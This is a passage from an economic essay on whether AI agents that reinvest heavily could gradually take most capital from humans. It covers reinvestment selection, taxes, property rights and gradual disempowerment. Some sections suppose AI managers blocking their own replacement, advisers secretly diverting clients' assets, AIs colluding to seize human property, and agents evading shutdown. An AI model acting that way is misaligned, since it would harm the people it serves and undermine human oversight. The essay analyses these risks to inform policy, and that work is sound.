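| 5 units | 15% | 100 units | Zero, because the money runs out after 92 years |
| 9.9 units (half of income) | 10% | 99 units | Tends to zero, though wealth keeps growing |

The last row shows the running example's rule, under which people always consume half their income. This commits all 99 units of their wealth to their own consumption, so nothing is left to compound at the full rate. Humans keep a lasting share against rivals who consume nothing only if they start with more wealth than they need to pay for their future consumption.

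Actual behaviour probably lies between the two rules. In the Norwegian tax records, richer households consumed a smaller fraction of their income than others once the economists counted capital gains as income. Nobody knows whether this pattern would continue at a thousand times today's incomes. If Ramsey was right that a finite income can buy "bliss", people would eventually consume a fixed sum.

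AI agents may consume as well. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* that if AIs own capital and have goals of their own, economists should probably count what they spend on those goals as consumption. An agent that spent a tenth of its income on calculating digits of pi would lose some of its share of capital to humans who consumed only a fixed sum and reinvested the rest.

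These calculations treat humanity as a single owner. Suppose instead that the poorer half of people own 2 of the 99 units of capital, that each half consumes 2.5 units a year, and that nobody shares. The poorer half would need 12.5 units to sustain its consumption, so it uses up its capital within a year. The richer half starts with 97 units, and its capital grows without limit. The human share then settles at 98.8 percent, slightly higher than before, because half of humanity can no longer consume anything.

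### Why AI agents might come to own most capital

Some writers expect AI agents to gain share even if humans save heavily. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares humans after automation to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats became a minor force within a century or two, in many countries without violence, even though they had owned most capital and run the political system. They had seemed well placed to profit from industry because it needed enormous investment.

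One reason was that the new capital took new forms. Factories and railways earned more than farmland, and people who started with little could build them. Aristocrats could in principle have sold their land and bought shares across the whole economy, but much of the growth came from firms that didn't exist yet, and many founders bought one factory with a small loan and reinvested the profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital that people will find just as hard to buy in advance.

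Owners of the old capital also knew too little to charge the full value of what they supplied. Suppose a field yields £100 a year above a tenant's living costs. The landlord knows this and sets the rent at £95. An industrialist could earn £1,000 from a factory on the same field, but the landlord knows only farming and accepts £120. The industrialist keeps £880 and can build more factories. Millidge thinks human investors would undercharge AI agents for the same reason.

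Even a small leak compounds. If 1 percent of value goes to newcomers in each "round" of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically, and Millidge suspects that incumbents today keep less than half. How quickly the share shrinks depends on what flows back. Let $h$ be the human share, $\ell$ the fraction of returns on human capital that ends up with AI agents, and $m$ the fraction of returns on AI capital that ends up with humans. If everybody earns the return $r$ and reinvests everything,

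$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\ell\, r\, h + m\, r\,(1-h), \qquad h \to \frac{m}{\ell+m}$$

Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year and humans lose a fixed fraction of their returns to AI agents, with nothing flowing back. The human share of capital then halves every 347 years if that fraction is 1 percent, and every 7 years if it is 50 percent. But if 1 percent of returns flows in each direction, the human share settles at one half. Millidge calls it mathematically impossible for incumbents to keep their position without capturing all new value. That is true only if no capital flows back to them, and rent, taxes and AI business failures could all send some back.

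A larger gap in the analogy is that industrialists were free people who could own factories. If the aristocrats had owned the industrialists, the aristocrats would have kept the profits. AI agents need a similar freedom before they can accumulate anything, and Millidge sees little commercial reason to build agents that work for themselves. He expects such agents to arise through mistakes, through malicious people, or as agents are gradually given more autonomy. The essay is therefore more convincing about what would happen once many AI agents owned capital than about how they would come to own it.

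*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that a human who owns a company run by AIs might rationally pay a successful AI manager a salary, in the form of permission to use some of the company's assets for the AI's own goals. An owner who thinks the manager will work better for 1 percent of the profits has a reason to let that share pass from human to AI control.

Trammell and Patel assumed in their essay that the heirs of today's rich would own the future. In a reply that drew on Millidge's essay, Kulveit wrote that capital will probably end up with AIs, which will have better information than human investors, and that the human share will fall to roughly zero.

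### Whether AI agents could save anything

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis of countries outgrowing the world, doubts that AIs would have money to accumulate. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, copying may push their pay down to their running costs, as Robin Hanson predicted for brain emulations, and they would then spend everything on renting computers.

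Restrepo (2025) derives a similar limit for people. Once computers can do all economically valuable work, human wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero. An AI that rents its hardware is also a worker, so the income goes to whoever owns the hardware.

A critic in the comments replied that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, since competition pushes their revenue down to their costs. Yet some companies earn more than they spend for years because of their size or their networks of users, and invest the difference. Davidson conceded that AI pay would probably not fall all the way to the limit, but thought it might come close.

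Low pay would slow AI accumulation rather than stop it. Competition between workers lowers wages, but an agent that owns capital earns the same return as any other owner. If the AI agents in the running example started with a millionth of all wealth instead of 1 percent, they would own half after about 150 years instead of 51. On Davidson's argument, the human share is permanently protected only if AIs never save anything or humans recover what AIs save. He suggests taxing AI income at more than 50 percent. By the equation above, if humans received half the returns on AI capital and 10 percent of the returns on human capital went to AIs, the human share would settle at 83 percent.

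### Whether human investors could keep up

Davidson also answers Millidge's point about information by arguing that people could have AIs invest for them, much as they now use venture capital funds, and so would know as much as their rivals. Another participant objected that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, however good their advice. Such restrictions favour well-connected people over everyone else, but they would probably exclude AI agents at least as strictly, so they do little to move wealth from humans to AIs.

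AI advisers seem a good answer to the landlord's problem if they are loyal. An adviser that kept 1 percent of its clients' assets each year for its own use would take a twentieth of a 20 percent return, which is enough to halve the human share every 69 years. Competition between advisers should push such fees down if clients can tell what they are paying. In a more pessimistic scenario that Davidson uses to test his own view, people can compete only by using AIs that divert over 99 percent of the value to the AIs' own ends. Even with perfectly loyal advisers, humans who consumed half their income would still lose share to owners who reinvested more.

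### Whether human property would be safe

All of this assumes that AIs respect human property. Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, thinks they would have good reasons to. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Filan (2026), he proposes letting AIs with lasting goals earn wages and own anything a person can. He argues that these AIs would then rely on secure property themselves, so they would hesitate to set a precedent by robbing humans, even if humans did no work at all.

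Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's property, worth about a trillion dollars, and divide it up. They could change the constitution to allow it, but people elsewhere would fear being next and have less reason to work and invest. He also cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, though Russia was also in a civil war, so confiscation can't account for the whole collapse.

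Filan objected that property rights are valuable because they help their holders do useful work, so AIs would gain little from extending them to humans who produce nothing. AIs could adopt a rule that only owners who do no useful work lose their property, and no working AI would feel threatened. Assadi replied that today's best AI will soon be obsolete and live on its savings, as humans do, so it won't want such a rule. If upgrades could keep AIs from becoming obsolete, Assadi added, they might keep humans useful too. Filan thought AIs would probably be easier to upgrade than humans, and Assadi suggested that emulations of humans would share this advantage.

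Assadi's argument is reasonable if many kinds of AI trade with each other and expect to be overtaken. It is much weaker if one family of AIs dominates, or if AIs can easily agree on a rule that exempts them. Mowshowitz expects AIs to coordinate against human owners while respecting each other's property, and notes that groups with wealth but no power have often been treated this way.

AIs' temptation to seize human wealth depends on how large the human share is. Suppose a seizure would disrupt trade enough to destroy 5 percent of all wealth, and that the AIs would bear the loss. They would profit if humans owned 50 percent, but not if humans owned 1 percent. A small share could therefore be safer than a large one. But people with little wealth could do less to resist, which would make a seizure less disruptive.

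### Ownership without control

Humans could lose control of capital while still legally owning it. Millidge points out that shareholders already have little say in how companies are run. They hold small stakes in many firms, while managers concentrate on one and know it far better. If AI managers thought faster and coordinated more easily, shareholders might lose their practical power long before they lost their legal share.

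*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from companies to the economy, culture and the state. They argue that the economy serves human wants mainly because humans do most of the work and buy most of the output. In the United States, labour receives about 60 percent of national income and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. As AIs take over work and purchasing decisions, both reasons weaken. A company that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't, so owners voluntarily hand control to AIs.

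Selection for reinvestment makes this worse. Suppose most human-owned firms pay out half their profits because their owners want the money, while the AI managers of a few firms retain 95 percent and can block attempts to replace them or sell the assets. At these reinvestment rates, which are the same as in the running example, the AI-managed firms would go from 1 percent of capital to half in 51 years if every firm earned 20 percent a year. Humans would still legally own everything, but they would no longer control half of it, so the human share would have fallen by half.

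Davidson thinks such outcomes depend on AIs that don't serve their owners' interests. An owner with a loyal AI can let it run the business without supervision and still collect the profits, so competition gives the owner no reason to give up ownership. He finds it more plausible that a few humans end up with most of the power. Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, similarly thought that machine intelligence might "crystallize" existing influence, though he called this far from certain.

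Kulveit replied to Davidson by asking whom the AIs would be loyal to. A company's AI might serve the company, and a government's AI the state, instead of the people nominally in charge. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Its medieval predecessors collected money that the king could spend. It still collects in the king's name, but he has almost no say over it. Another commenter objected that kings lost their powers through civil war, revolution and the threat of both, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual, peaceful change.

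Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, similarly criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming that feedback only ever strengthens the risks and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who expected to lose control might strike, organize or elect governments that restrict AI, long before their share of wealth fell to 1 percent. History supports his view that conflict is likely, but it doesn't show that the people resisting would win once the economy and the army could run without them.

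Legal design could preserve some human control. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares ways of sharing capital among citizens. A national investment fund that used its votes aggressively might give people more influence over firms than scattered individual holdings would, especially if those holdings carried no votes. Either arrangement would give people more control than a cash income.

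### What a small share would buy

A tiny share of a vast economy could still pay for a very comfortable life. Kulveit and colleagues use the term *relative disempowerment* for a future in which people stay rich in absolute terms but have less and less influence over what the economy does. Millidge suggests that many descendants of aristocrats live better than their ancestors did, because modern medicine and travel are worth more than a lordship.

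In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming, because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. How soon this might happen depends on how much of a scarce resource people need. Suppose they need 5 percent of all land, own none of it, and compete with AI agents that spend 0.1 percent of their wealth on rent each year. When humans hold 1 percent of all wealth, they must spend about 0.5 percent of that wealth on rent each year, which they can easily afford with a 20 percent return. In the running example, their share falls to 0.01 percent 51 years later, and they would then need to spend over half their wealth on rent each year, which they couldn't afford. People who had kept enough land for their own needs would avoid this problem as long as the law protected their ownership. Millidge also thinks AIs might find it easier to expand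 into space than to price humans out.

Taxes could support people whose share had become tiny. When AI agents own 99 percent of wealth in the running example, a 1 percent tax on their capital income would roughly triple human consumption. Mowshowitz makes the same point about very small taxes, but adds that somebody has to be able to collect them. Growiec and colleagues find that a basic income would have to rise with total capital income to keep pace, and that capital owners would have an incentive to lobby for slower increases.

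Whether people could insist on such payments depends on how much power they have. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour gives society less reason to care about people. Trammell and Patel hope that democracy could survive anyway, since power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce. They mention engineered viruses as an extreme example. Kulveit replied that viruses threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that such a state would have a reason to keep its human population small and confined.

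People who lived entirely on capital would also have less protection against a single mistake or theft. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage and save again, but under full automation, someone who loses all their capital may have no other income.

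## Forces that weaken selection for reinvestment

The human share falls in these calculations because AI agents keep reinvesting more than people do, without interruption, for decades. This requires all four premises to hold: owners reinvest different fractions of their income, the differences last, returns hold up as capital grows, and property is safe. Many forces could make one of these premises false, but competition would gradually weaken some of those forces.

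### Scarce labour, land and materials

Scarce labour lowers the return on capital (premise 3) and has probably weakened selection for reinvestment more than any other force so far. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives reasons to think this effect is temporary. He calls work a "bottleneck" if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as is likely true of energy production, and "supplementary" if growth can continue without more of it, as may be true of hospitality or design. If AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and computing power keeps growing, the economy eventually automates all the bottlenecks, because leaving even one to a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy.

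Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about $10^{21}$ operations a second and that one human brain performs $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. If replacing a worker takes as much computing as a brain does, replacing all eight billion people would take 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of all existing computers. On these estimates, computing capacity has grown about tenfold every six years since 2007. At that pace it would match that of all human brains in roughly 30 to 40 years, and labour would then earn at most half of all income.

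The brake would last longer if some bottleneck work were reserved for humans, for instance by requiring police to be human. But Trammell and Patel point out that if wages keep rising and machines can do the work at some price, replacing people eventually becomes profitable. A country that allowed this would also outgrow one that didn't.

Even a permanent bottleneck wouldn't stop wealth from concentrating. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which capital needs labour, which limits how much output extra capital can add. The ratio of capital to output stabilises, but wealth still concentrates because some owners persistently earn higher returns than others.

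Land, energy or minerals could replace labour as the brake. Suppose that production in the running example also needs a resource in fixed supply, that its owners spend all their rent, and that nothing wears out. The return on capital starts at 20 percent and falls as capital accumulates:

| Fixed resource's share of income | Years until AI agents own half of the other capital | Return on capital by then |
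|---|---|---|
| None | 51 | 20% |
| 5% | 59 | 15% |
| 30% | 130 | 3.5% |
| 67% | 550 | 0.4% |

The last row shows the textbook economy from the start of the argument, in which labour was the fixed resource. Natural resources now earn about 5 percent of world income, so they would delay the AI agents by less than a decade. Trammell and Patel expect that share to stay low for a long time, and to approach 100 percent only as solar panels and robot factories fill the world. High prices also encourage people to look for substitutes and new supplies. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives the example of rare earths, whose known deposits are fixed today but could grow with exploration.

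Owners of scarce resources also keep receiving income from them without reinvesting any of it. If people own all the land and rent is 5 percent of total income, they receive that 5 percent forever, even if they spend all of it. But an owner who spends more than the rent has to sell land or borrow against it, and the likely buyers are those who save the most. Rents therefore preserve a human share of income only for people who can't sell or never want to.

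### When differences or growth run out

Selection uses up the differences in reinvestment that drive it (premise 1). If everyone earns the same return $r$, the average reinvestment rate $\bar{s}$, weighted by wealth, rises at a speed that depends on how much owners' rates vary:

$$\frac{d\bar{s}}{dt} = r\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$$

Selection for reinvestment is weak when owners reinvest similar shares of their returns. Suppose the return is 20 percent, half of all wealth belongs to owners who reinvest 95 percent of their returns, and the other half belongs to owners who reinvest 50 percent. The average reinvestment rate, weighted by wealth, then rises by about one percentage point a year. If the second group reinvests 94 percent instead, the average rises by only 0.0005 percentage points a year. AI agents that started with 1 percent of wealth and reinvested 95 percent while everyone else reinvested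 94 percent would need 2,300 years to own half.

This helps people only if they save nearly as much as the AI agents do. People who consume half their income will have lost almost all their share by the time the remaining owners reinvest at similar rates. Competition can't weaken this force, because competition makes the owners alike, but a newcomer who reinvests more can restart selection. At a return of 20 percent, the wealth of an owner who reinvests everything grows one percentage point a year faster than that of an owner who reinvests 95 percent.

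Growth could also end before selection finishes. In *The Age of Em*, excerpted in Business Insider as *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, Hanson calculates that another million years of growth at the last century's rates would multiply the economy by $10^{3000}$. He thinks this is physically impossible, so growth must stop "soon" on a cosmic timescale.

Selection requires far less growth than that when reinvestment rates differ widely. In the running example, the economy has grown to about 330 times its original size when AI agents own half of it, and to 2.7 million times when they own 99 percent. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach $10^{54}$ operations a second, or $10^{33}$ times today's level. If total wealth could grow that much, selection would be complete long before growth stopped.

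AI agents need far more growth to overtake people when people save almost as much as the agents do. If the agents reinvest 95 percent and people 90 percent, people's wealth also grows fast, and the agents would own only about 40 percent of the total after $10^{33}$-fold growth. Once there is nothing more to build, an owner who reinvests heavily can gain share only by buying what others sell, so people who spend no more than their capital income keep what they have.

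### Leaks from savers to spenders

Wealth can also pass from savers to spenders through gifts, taxes, theft or, as in Andolfatto and Redekop's model, inheritance by heirs who are less patient than their parents. These transfers weaken premise 2, because a fortune stops growing at the saver's rate once a spender owns it.

Suppose a fraction $m$ of savers' wealth passes to spenders each year, and let $d$ be the growth gap between the two groups before the leak. If spenders treat what they receive like the rest of their wealth, their share $h$ follows

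$$\frac{dh}{dt} = (1-h)(m - d\,h), \qquad h \to \frac{m}{d} \quad \text{if } m < d$$

The spenders' share moves toward $m/d$, because the leak adds more to it than the growth gap takes away when the share is below that level, and less when it is above. If $m$ is larger than $d$, the savers' share falls to zero.

The two gaps in the table are those of the running example, at returns of 20 and 100 percent.

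| Savers' wealth passing to spenders each year | Spenders' long-run share, 9-point gap | Spenders' long-run share, 45-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 11% | 2% |
| 2% | 22% | 4% |
| 5% | 56% | 11% |
| 10% | 100% | 22% |

A yearly levy of 2 percent on AI agents' wealth, paid to humans, would preserve a human share of about 22 percent in the slower economy but only about 4 percent in the faster one. A levy on income would rise and fall with the return, so if AI agents paid 10 percent of their capital income to humans, the human share would settle at about 22 percent at either rate of return.

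This works only if people invest the payments as they do their other wealth. If they spend the proceeds of a 2 percent levy immediately, the growth gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 7. AI agents then own half of all wealth after 66 years instead of 51, and the human share still tends to zero. People would consume a great deal in the meantime, but they would depend on somebody continuing to collect the levy.

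Savers also have reasons to prevent these losses of wealth. Trammell and Patel expect squandering to be the only remaining limit on family fortunes under full automation. They therefore expect more investment in "commitment technology", such as trusts that heirs can't raid or AI agents that can't abandon a fixed policy.

Suppose all savers lose 1 percent of their wealth a year, except for a few who have stopped their losses and start with a hundredth of the savers' wealth. These few grow one percentage point faster than the other savers and own half of the savers' wealth after about 460 years. As their share grows, the savers' average loss shrinks and the spenders' share of wealth falls towards zero, so such losses protect spenders permanently only if no saver can avoid them.

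### People choose which AI systems to copy

People can also stop AI agents from accumulating wealth by deciding which ones to copy, retrain or shut down. Retraining breaks premise 2, because an agent's successor may not save as it did. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that people have less control over this than they think, because evolutionary forces also influence which systems spread and which disappear.

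In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that breeding is also a form of selection. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by deciding which animals reproduce, and people still decide which AI systems get successors. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it submissive or even sycophantic rather than inclined to acquire resources.

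But usefulness can include making money. An investor who always keeps the trading agent with the largest balance is selecting for agents that accumulate wealth. Boudry and Friederich warn that domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred some dogs to fight and armies may want aggressive AI. An obedient agent will also reinvest everything if its owner tells it to. Obedience can therefore keep wealth in human hands, but it doesn't stop the people who save most from owning a growing share of it.

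Boudry and Friederich doubt that market competition would undo this domestication. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that seem dangerous. The security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although its critics also predicted that competition would erode safety. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI has far more uses than a reactor and is harder to understand.

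The comparison is weaker for reinvestment than for safety. Passengers have reason to care about crashes, but a customer buying a sandwich has little reason to care whether the AI that runs the shop keeps the profit, so owners or regulators would have to care instead.

People would also have to act quickly. By the leakage formula, agents that save for themselves eventually disappear from the running example's slower economy if people shut down more than 9 percent of them each year, measured by wealth, and recover their assets. In the faster economy, the threshold is 45 percent. But some agents might be better at hiding, and if a few lost only 1 percent of their wealth a year this way, they would survive and could reduce the human share to 11 percent in the slower economy. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry points out that evolution is good at producing pests that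 evade eradication. After centuries of effort, people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox.

Biologists and AI researchers disagree about how close AI is to escaping human selection. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry counts current AI development as breeding because people set the benchmarks and decide what to copy. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answer that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before taking cost-effective precautions against a serious threat.

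In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want a measurable test of when an AI system can evolve, so that regulators know when to step in. For reinvestment, a sensible test would be whether an agent can pay for copies of itself with money that its owner can't take back. None of the AI-run shops and cafés described earlier is close to passing this test.

### Managers, seizure and a single authority

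Managers who spend an owner's money on themselves have the same effect as an owner who consumes more. In the running example, managers would have to divert almost half of what the AI agents reinvest to remove the agents' advantage. Smaller losses only slow selection, and owners with cheaper or more honest managers outgrow the rest. Some managers may speed up selection, because they would rather run a larger firm than pay dividends.

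Seizure violates premise 4, but a single seizure only delays the growth of the AI agents' share. If people seized enough to cut that share back to 1 percent, it would grow back to half after 51 years at a return of 20 percent, or after 10 years at 100 percent. To keep the share below half, people would have to repeat the seizure at least that often, against owners who could spend more on defence each time.

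The fear of seizure may matter more than seizure itself. With $\gamma = 1$, an owner with a discount rate of 1 percent reinvests 95 percent of a 20 percent return. A 5 percent yearly chance of losing everything raises the owner's effective discount rate to 6 percent and cuts reinvestment to 70 percent. An agent with a hard-coded rule would keep reinvesting at the same rate despite the risk.

AI agents could also seize property, as Mowshowitz expects. The human share would then fall much faster than reinvestment alone could reduce it.

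A single authority, like Bostrom's singleton, could end the contest by limiting how much anyone may reinvest, but it would need to cover nearly everyone. If it governs 99 percent of all capital and holds growth there to 10 percent a year, while the other 1 percent grows by 19 percent, the outsiders own half of everything after 51 years, as the AI agents do in the running example. The authority would have to bring the outsiders under its control early, while it was still much stronger. Hanson's space colonists would be harder to control, since nobody can catch them once they are far enough ahead.

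### Taxes on consumption and capital

Trammell and Patel describe a flat consumption tax, which the government returns as equal payments to everyone, that would be perfectly efficient in an AK economy. It does not discourage work, which no longer matters for production, or saving, because it makes spending equally expensive in every year. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax amounts to a one-time levy on existing wealth. A 100 percent tax doubles prices, so every fortune buys half as much, but fortunes still grow as fast as they would without the tax.

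Wealth therefore still ends up completely concentrated. The payments raise what poorer people consume, but the less patient ones want to spend the money as it arrives, or even borrow against future payments, so they never build up capital. The payments play the same role as wages in Becker's steady state, where impatient households had an income but the most patient household owned everything. Trammell and Patel conclude that to prevent this, a person's future tax bill has to take a larger fraction of their wealth as they get richer.

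They therefore favour a steeply progressive tax on capital. In the running example, AI agents would grow no faster than people if they paid 47 percent of their capital income in tax and people paid nothing. The agents would reinvest 95 percent of the remaining 53 percent, which is about half their capital income and the same share that people reinvest. This tax rate does not depend on the return on capital. But the tax would slow growth. When each group owns half of all wealth, the economy grows by 14.5 percent a year without the tax, but by only 10 percent with it if people spend the revenue.

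Taxing large inheritances might do less to discourage saving, since about half of what people leave behind is money they expected to spend while alive. Taxing every fortune at 40 percent once every 30 years takes about 1.7 percent a year, which is enough to preserve a 19 percent human share in the slower economy if people invest the proceeds. But Mowshowitz doesn't expect very rich people or AIs in this future to die. If that is right, the tax would favour owners who live forever.

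Albrecht objects that savers can avoid a capital tax by not saving, and that workers then bear the cost. If savers require a 4 percent return after tax, a 50 percent tax on capital income means capital must earn 8 percent before tax. In a textbook economy where a third of income goes to capital and capital doesn't wear out, the capital stock then shrinks by about 65 percent and wages fall by 29 percent. A flat tax wouldn't stop concentration either, because the most patient household would still own whatever capital remained.

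Albrecht's objection is strong for the years before full automation, when people still depend on wages. It matters less in an AK economy with a 20 percent return, where the same savers would keep accumulating until the tax took 80 percent of their capital income.

Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage, in which an AI owns all the capital and spends some of it on its own goals. A tax on human consumption can't reach that spending, so they model a tax on the AI's capital instead. They compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, where taking too much now leaves less to grow for later. With $\gamma = 1$, the best yearly tax rate equals people's discount rate, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4 percent, however productive the AI is and whatever its goals are. With $\gamma = 2$, and capital that would grow by 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 percent.

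In this model people consume all the levy revenue, so the AI still owns everything. If they invested it instead, a 4 percent levy in the running example's slower economy would preserve a human share of 44 percent. An 11 percent levy would gradually move all capital to people, because it exceeds the 9-point growth gap.

Land and other fixed resources can be taxed without shrinking or leaving. Korinek and Lockwood also mention radio spectrum and satellite orbits, which could become more valuable in an AI economy. But Trammell and Patel point out that nobody would want to own land if the tax exceeded the rent. A resource tax can therefore raise no more than the resources earn, and it doesn't affect the compounding growth of machines.

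### Spending limits and capital flight

A minimum spending rate directly weakens premise 1 by forcing heavy savers to spend at rates closer to everyone else's. Trammell and Patel suggest extending to individuals the kind of rule that already applies to American foundations. If the government confiscates any part of the required minimum that an owner fails to spend, the rule is a 100 percent tax on saving above a set level.

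The minimum has to rise with returns. At a return of 20 percent, the AI agents in the running example would have to spend 10 percent of their wealth each year to grow no faster than people. At 100 percent, they would have to spend half of it. At the 20 percent return, a 5 percent minimum would mean the agents owned half of all wealth after 92 years instead of 51. At the 100 percent return, it would change nothing, because they already spend that much.

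Governments that set a minimum spending rate would also have to define spending. Trammell and Patel note that owners might count research or other investments as spending. Mowshowitz fears that owners would comply by wasting resources on an enormous scale. The poorest people might need a maximum rate instead, to keep them from using up the capital that they and their descendants will live on.

All these taxes and limits have to reach capital wherever it goes. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital more mobile, for three reasons:

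- Owners can move capital by replacing old equipment somewhere else. AI chips lose about 30 percent of their value a year, so half the value of a data centre is gone in two years.
- Robot factories don't need local workers, so they can go almost anywhere.
- New technology may let capital operate in international waters or in space, outside every country's jurisdiction.

Large countries can pressure tax havens today because the havens' economies are small. A 2010 American law threatened a 30 percent tax on payments to foreign banks that failed to report American account holders, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. Such threats might fail against a haven that had outgrown the countries making them. An AI agent might also move to a haven more readily than a rich person, who cares where they live.

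Mowshowitz thinks governments could still tax capital worldwide, because they can impose capital controls and put pressure on weaker countries. He doubts that voters would still be in charge. If even one tax haven stays open, capital there escapes the tax and grows faster than capital elsewhere, so its share of the total rises.

### Who would hold the capital

What a government does with the revenue also affects selection. In a 2026 taxonomy for Epoch AI, Trammell and Anson Ho order the main proposals by how much control over capital they give people. The schemes also differ in who decides how much to reinvest:

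| Scheme | Who holds the capital | What happens to reinvestment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary giving by the rich | Existing owners | Owners who give less grow faster |
| Universal basic income (cash for everyone) | Existing owners | People gain capital only if they invest some of the cash |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | The state decides how much the fund reinvests |
| Universal basic capital (shares for everyone) | Individual citizens | Spenders sell to savers unless the law forbids it |
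| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Citizens, who can also shut down their machines | The same, but the capital is harder to seize |

A ban on selling shares wouldn't be enough to preserve people's share of wealth. If firms paid out half their profits and people spent the money, people's capital would still grow more slowly than the AI agents'. The ban would work if firms also retained 95 percent of their profits, because people would then be reinvesting as much as the agents, whether they wanted to or not.

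A sovereign wealth fund could reinvest as much of its income as AI agents do, on behalf of all citizens. Suppose the fund starts with 20 percent of all capital, AI agents own the rest and reinvest 95 percent of their income, and both earn 20 percent a year. If the fund pays out half its income, its share falls to 1 percent after 36 years. If it pays out 5 percent, it keeps its 20 percent share indefinitely, but citizens at first receive only a tenth as much. Voters would have to accept lower payments for about 26 years before they overtook those from the more generous fund.
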